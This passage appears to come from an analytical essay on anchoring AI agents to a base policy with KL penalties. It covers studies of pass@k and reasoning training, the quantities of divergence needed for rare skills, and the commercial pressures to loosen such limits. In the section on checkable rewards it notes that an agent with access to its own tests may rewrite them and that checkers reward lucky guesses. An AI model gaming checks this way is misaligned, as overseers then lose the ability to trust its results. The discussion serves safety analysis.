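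In the experiments of *Gradient Regularization*, resets led to about the same proxy reward as a single run but a significantly higher true reward. The paper attributes this to the path that training takes, which a comparison of optima leaves out. So resets may well improve an agent's work, even though they let it move further from human behaviour.

#### With and without

Few studies directly compare training with and without the penalty. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did so in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, training a model on mathematics once without the penalty and once with a penalty coefficient of 0.001. Both versions were about equally likely to solve a problem on the first try, but the version trained with the penalty solved far fewer problems when each had 128 tries at each problem.

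That is surprising, because a penalty for leaving the base policy should preserve variety. Liu and colleagues did find that without a penalty, their model's word choices soon became nearly predictable, and that a penalty with a weight of 0.0001 slowed this down. But the two experiments used different starting models and penalty weights, and varied wording isn't the same as a variety of correct solutions. Together they don't settle whether the penalty reduces performance on checkable tasks. Neither team tested whether the penalty prevented harm.

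#### Checkable rewards can still mislead

Developers who drop the penalty usually reason that a program can't be fooled the way a model of human preferences can. The August 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the penalty as typical for training on human preferences.

But checkers test only part of what matters. As Wang and colleagues point out, a program that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning, and an agent with access to its own tests may rewrite them. Keeping the penalty for diverging from the base policy would help only partly, because, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows, it limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. The chance of cheating is guaranteed to stay small only if the base policy rarely cheats and the divergence is also small.

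### How much the base model can already do

How much an anchor limits capability depends on how rarely the base policy produces good work. If the base policy solves a problem once in k attempts, an agent that always solves it needs a divergence of only ln k nats, provided it keeps the correct solutions in their original proportions. That is 4.9 nats for one success in 128 attempts and 6.9 for one in 1,024.

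Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on checkable rewards, using mathematics, code and questions about images. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had dozens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more than its trained version at 128 attempts.

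In one training run, the model's first-try success rate rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts fell. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but no longer solved some others.

Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics questions, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hard questions it had answered correctly. On competition problems, it did so for five of six. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems.

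If this pattern is general, much of the benefit of reasoning training lies within about six nats of the base model, and there may be a lot left to gain within that distance. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and the resulting models' first-try success rates stayed more than 40 percentage points below the base model's success rate with 256 attempts. An anchored agent could therefore improve considerably without doing anything that its base policy never does. A KL budget of six nats would still allow a one-in-a-million disaster to become common, but capping the density ratio at 256 would limit its probability to about one in 4,000.

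#### A puzzle the base model never solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) replied with a task that the model did not solve before training, so training had no correct solutions to make more frequent. They adapted *Manufactoria*, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by coloured patterns. They wrote a new programming language for it and designed new puzzles, so that no model could have seen either. A small open model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles of one type.

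Ordinary training failed because the model never solved a puzzle, so there was nothing to reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply and ended at 100 percent.

If the base model failed all 12,800 attempts, its true success rate was probably below one in 4,000. The trained model must then have moved more than 8 nats from it on a typical puzzle, and the real figure could be many times higher.

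In separate tasks about simulating bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised. They mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of idea, such as noticing that certain starting positions make the ball repeat its path forever.

#### Combining skills

Later work has tried to explain when training goes beyond the base model. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts the sceptical findings with ProRL's claim that long training lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails on even with extensive sampling. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it never produced before.

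*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested reinforcement learning on a task that required a model to combine facts from its memory with facts in the prompt. If the model had first learned the two skills separately, reinforcement learning improved it so much that the version from before this training couldn't match it even with 512 attempts. If the model had instead memorized examples of the combined task, the earlier version caught up within 32 attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, takes the similar view that training sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

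*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, November 2026) proposed measuring two things before training: how often a model produces a complete solution, and how well it carries out each component when someone else arranges them. If both are high, training amplifies an ability the model already has. If the model can only carry out the components, it has to learn to combine them, and if it lacks the components, it has to acquire them first. In tests with three small language models, some that had mastered every component still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution that training could reward. A modest number of worked examples was enough for training to start working.

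The 100-step solution at the start is an extreme case of a missing combination. The base policy can easily produce each step, but it has almost no chance of producing the whole solution. An anchor reduces capability most in cases like this. Much valuable work probably has the same form, since companies and research projects consist largely of ordinary steps in an unusual order.

How rare a skill was matters more for anchoring than whether it counts as new. Qu points out that a solution found once in 100,000 attempts and one found once in five both count as amplification. Producing the rarer one reliably takes 11.5 nats, while the more common one takes 1.6. An agent allowed 11.5 nats has nearly enough room to cause a one-in-a-million disaster every time.

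Yue and colleagues also found one method that clearly widened the range of problems a model could solve, which was to train it on a stronger model's written reasoning. The trained model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts tested. Developers can use a model trained this way as the base policy, so that a task requires less divergence from it. But the base policy then imitates another AI, and the measured divergence no longer includes whatever that AI had learned to do differently from people.

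### What a model keeps by staying close

Staying close to the base model also protects the model's existing abilities. In 2025, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT compared ways of teaching models new tasks. The further a model's answers on the new task moved from the base model's, measured by KL divergence, the more of its earlier abilities it lost. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on worked examples, because it tended to find solutions closer to the base model.

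This gives developers a commercial reason to avoid needless divergence, since customers want a model that learns to write better code without getting worse at everything else. If a model forgets restraint copied from people as easily as it forgets its other abilities, low divergence should help to preserve that restraint too, though this is a guess. The finding doesn't justify strong penalties on divergence. Training can keep divergence low without a penalty, and the penalty in Yue and colleagues' experiment was accompanied by a narrower range of solutions. Xu and colleagues' summarizer, with its pessimistic reward model, also did good work despite diverging a lot.

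### The picture in late 2026

The developers of the strongest models say little about how they train them. *DAPO* reported in 2025 that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 left out key technical details, and most of what outsiders know about KL penalties comes from smaller, open models. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models had a KL penalty, but the open methods that dropped it appeared months later. Outsiders can only infer whether the leading models of late 2026 have one. The open research suggests that developers keep the penalty where the reward is a model of human preferences, and weaken, move or remove it where a program can check the result.

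During 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, which suggests that these proofs lie well outside what people usually produce. Suppose mathematicians had made 10,000 serious attempts at one of these problems and all had failed. Their chance of success per attempt was then probably below 3 in 10,000, so a system that reliably proves the result is at least 8 nats away from them. Failed attempts give only a lower limit, and the true distance could be hundreds of nats. An agent held to a budget small enough to keep one-in-a-million disasters rare would almost certainly not have found these proofs.

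The systems may not have diverged that far from their own base policies. A model trained on all of mathematics may assign a proof a higher probability than any single mathematician would, and a system that makes millions of attempts and checks each one can find a proof its model would rarely produce, without further training. Outsiders can't tell from the finished proof how much of the divergence came from the model and how much from the search.

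Mathematics is also where an AI least needs to be kept close to human behavior. A proof checker rejects every wrong proof, however strange, and a correct proof on a page does no harm by itself. The results show that very valuable work can differ greatly from what people usually do. They are weaker evidence about running a company or a power grid, where nobody can check a plan so completely and unusual plans are more dangerous.

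The distance also shrinks once mathematicians adopt a proof's methods and the next base policy learns from their work. An anchored agent could then use methods that an unanchored one had discovered, but always after a delay.

### Who would accept the cost

Most of the losses from an anchor fall on the developer and its customers, while much of the protection goes to other people. In the trading example, a firm that replaces its 0.1-quantilizer with a 0.01-quantilizer gains $24,000 in profit per decision and raises the expected damage to others by $90,000. The firm has a financial incentive to switch unless it must pay for the damage. If it had to pay for all of it, it would choose a q of about 0.05, even without any concern for the public.

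By this reasoning, a hospital, a bank or an insurer might accept a tight limit, because each has a lot to lose from a single disaster and much of its work is routine for experts. A laboratory competing to solve unsolved problems is the least likely to accept one. The same company could easily sell systems with and without the limit, and its most capable agents would then be the ones without it.

Competition makes it harder for developers to keep their AI close to people. Suppose two developers sell coding agents, and one stops anchoring its agent to human behavior and gains 10 percentage points on the tests buyers look at. Its rival loses customers now, and buyers can't see that the rival's agent is less likely to cause an accident. These incentives fit Byrnes's expectation that developers will turn to AI that searches for whatever works.

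The developers of the open methods of 2025 loosened the limit because they wanted training to continue past the point where it stalled, and the rewards seemed trustworthy. They didn't have to decide that capability mattered more than safety, because they saw the penalty mainly as a way to keep training stable and adjusted it like any other setting.

A developer can also keep the KL limit but change the base policy it is measured from. After the developer has reset the base policy a few times, or trained it on another AI's reasoning, an agent may be within two nats of it and still behave very differently from any person. A rule or contract that set a KL budget would therefore have to specify the base policy as well as the number of nats.
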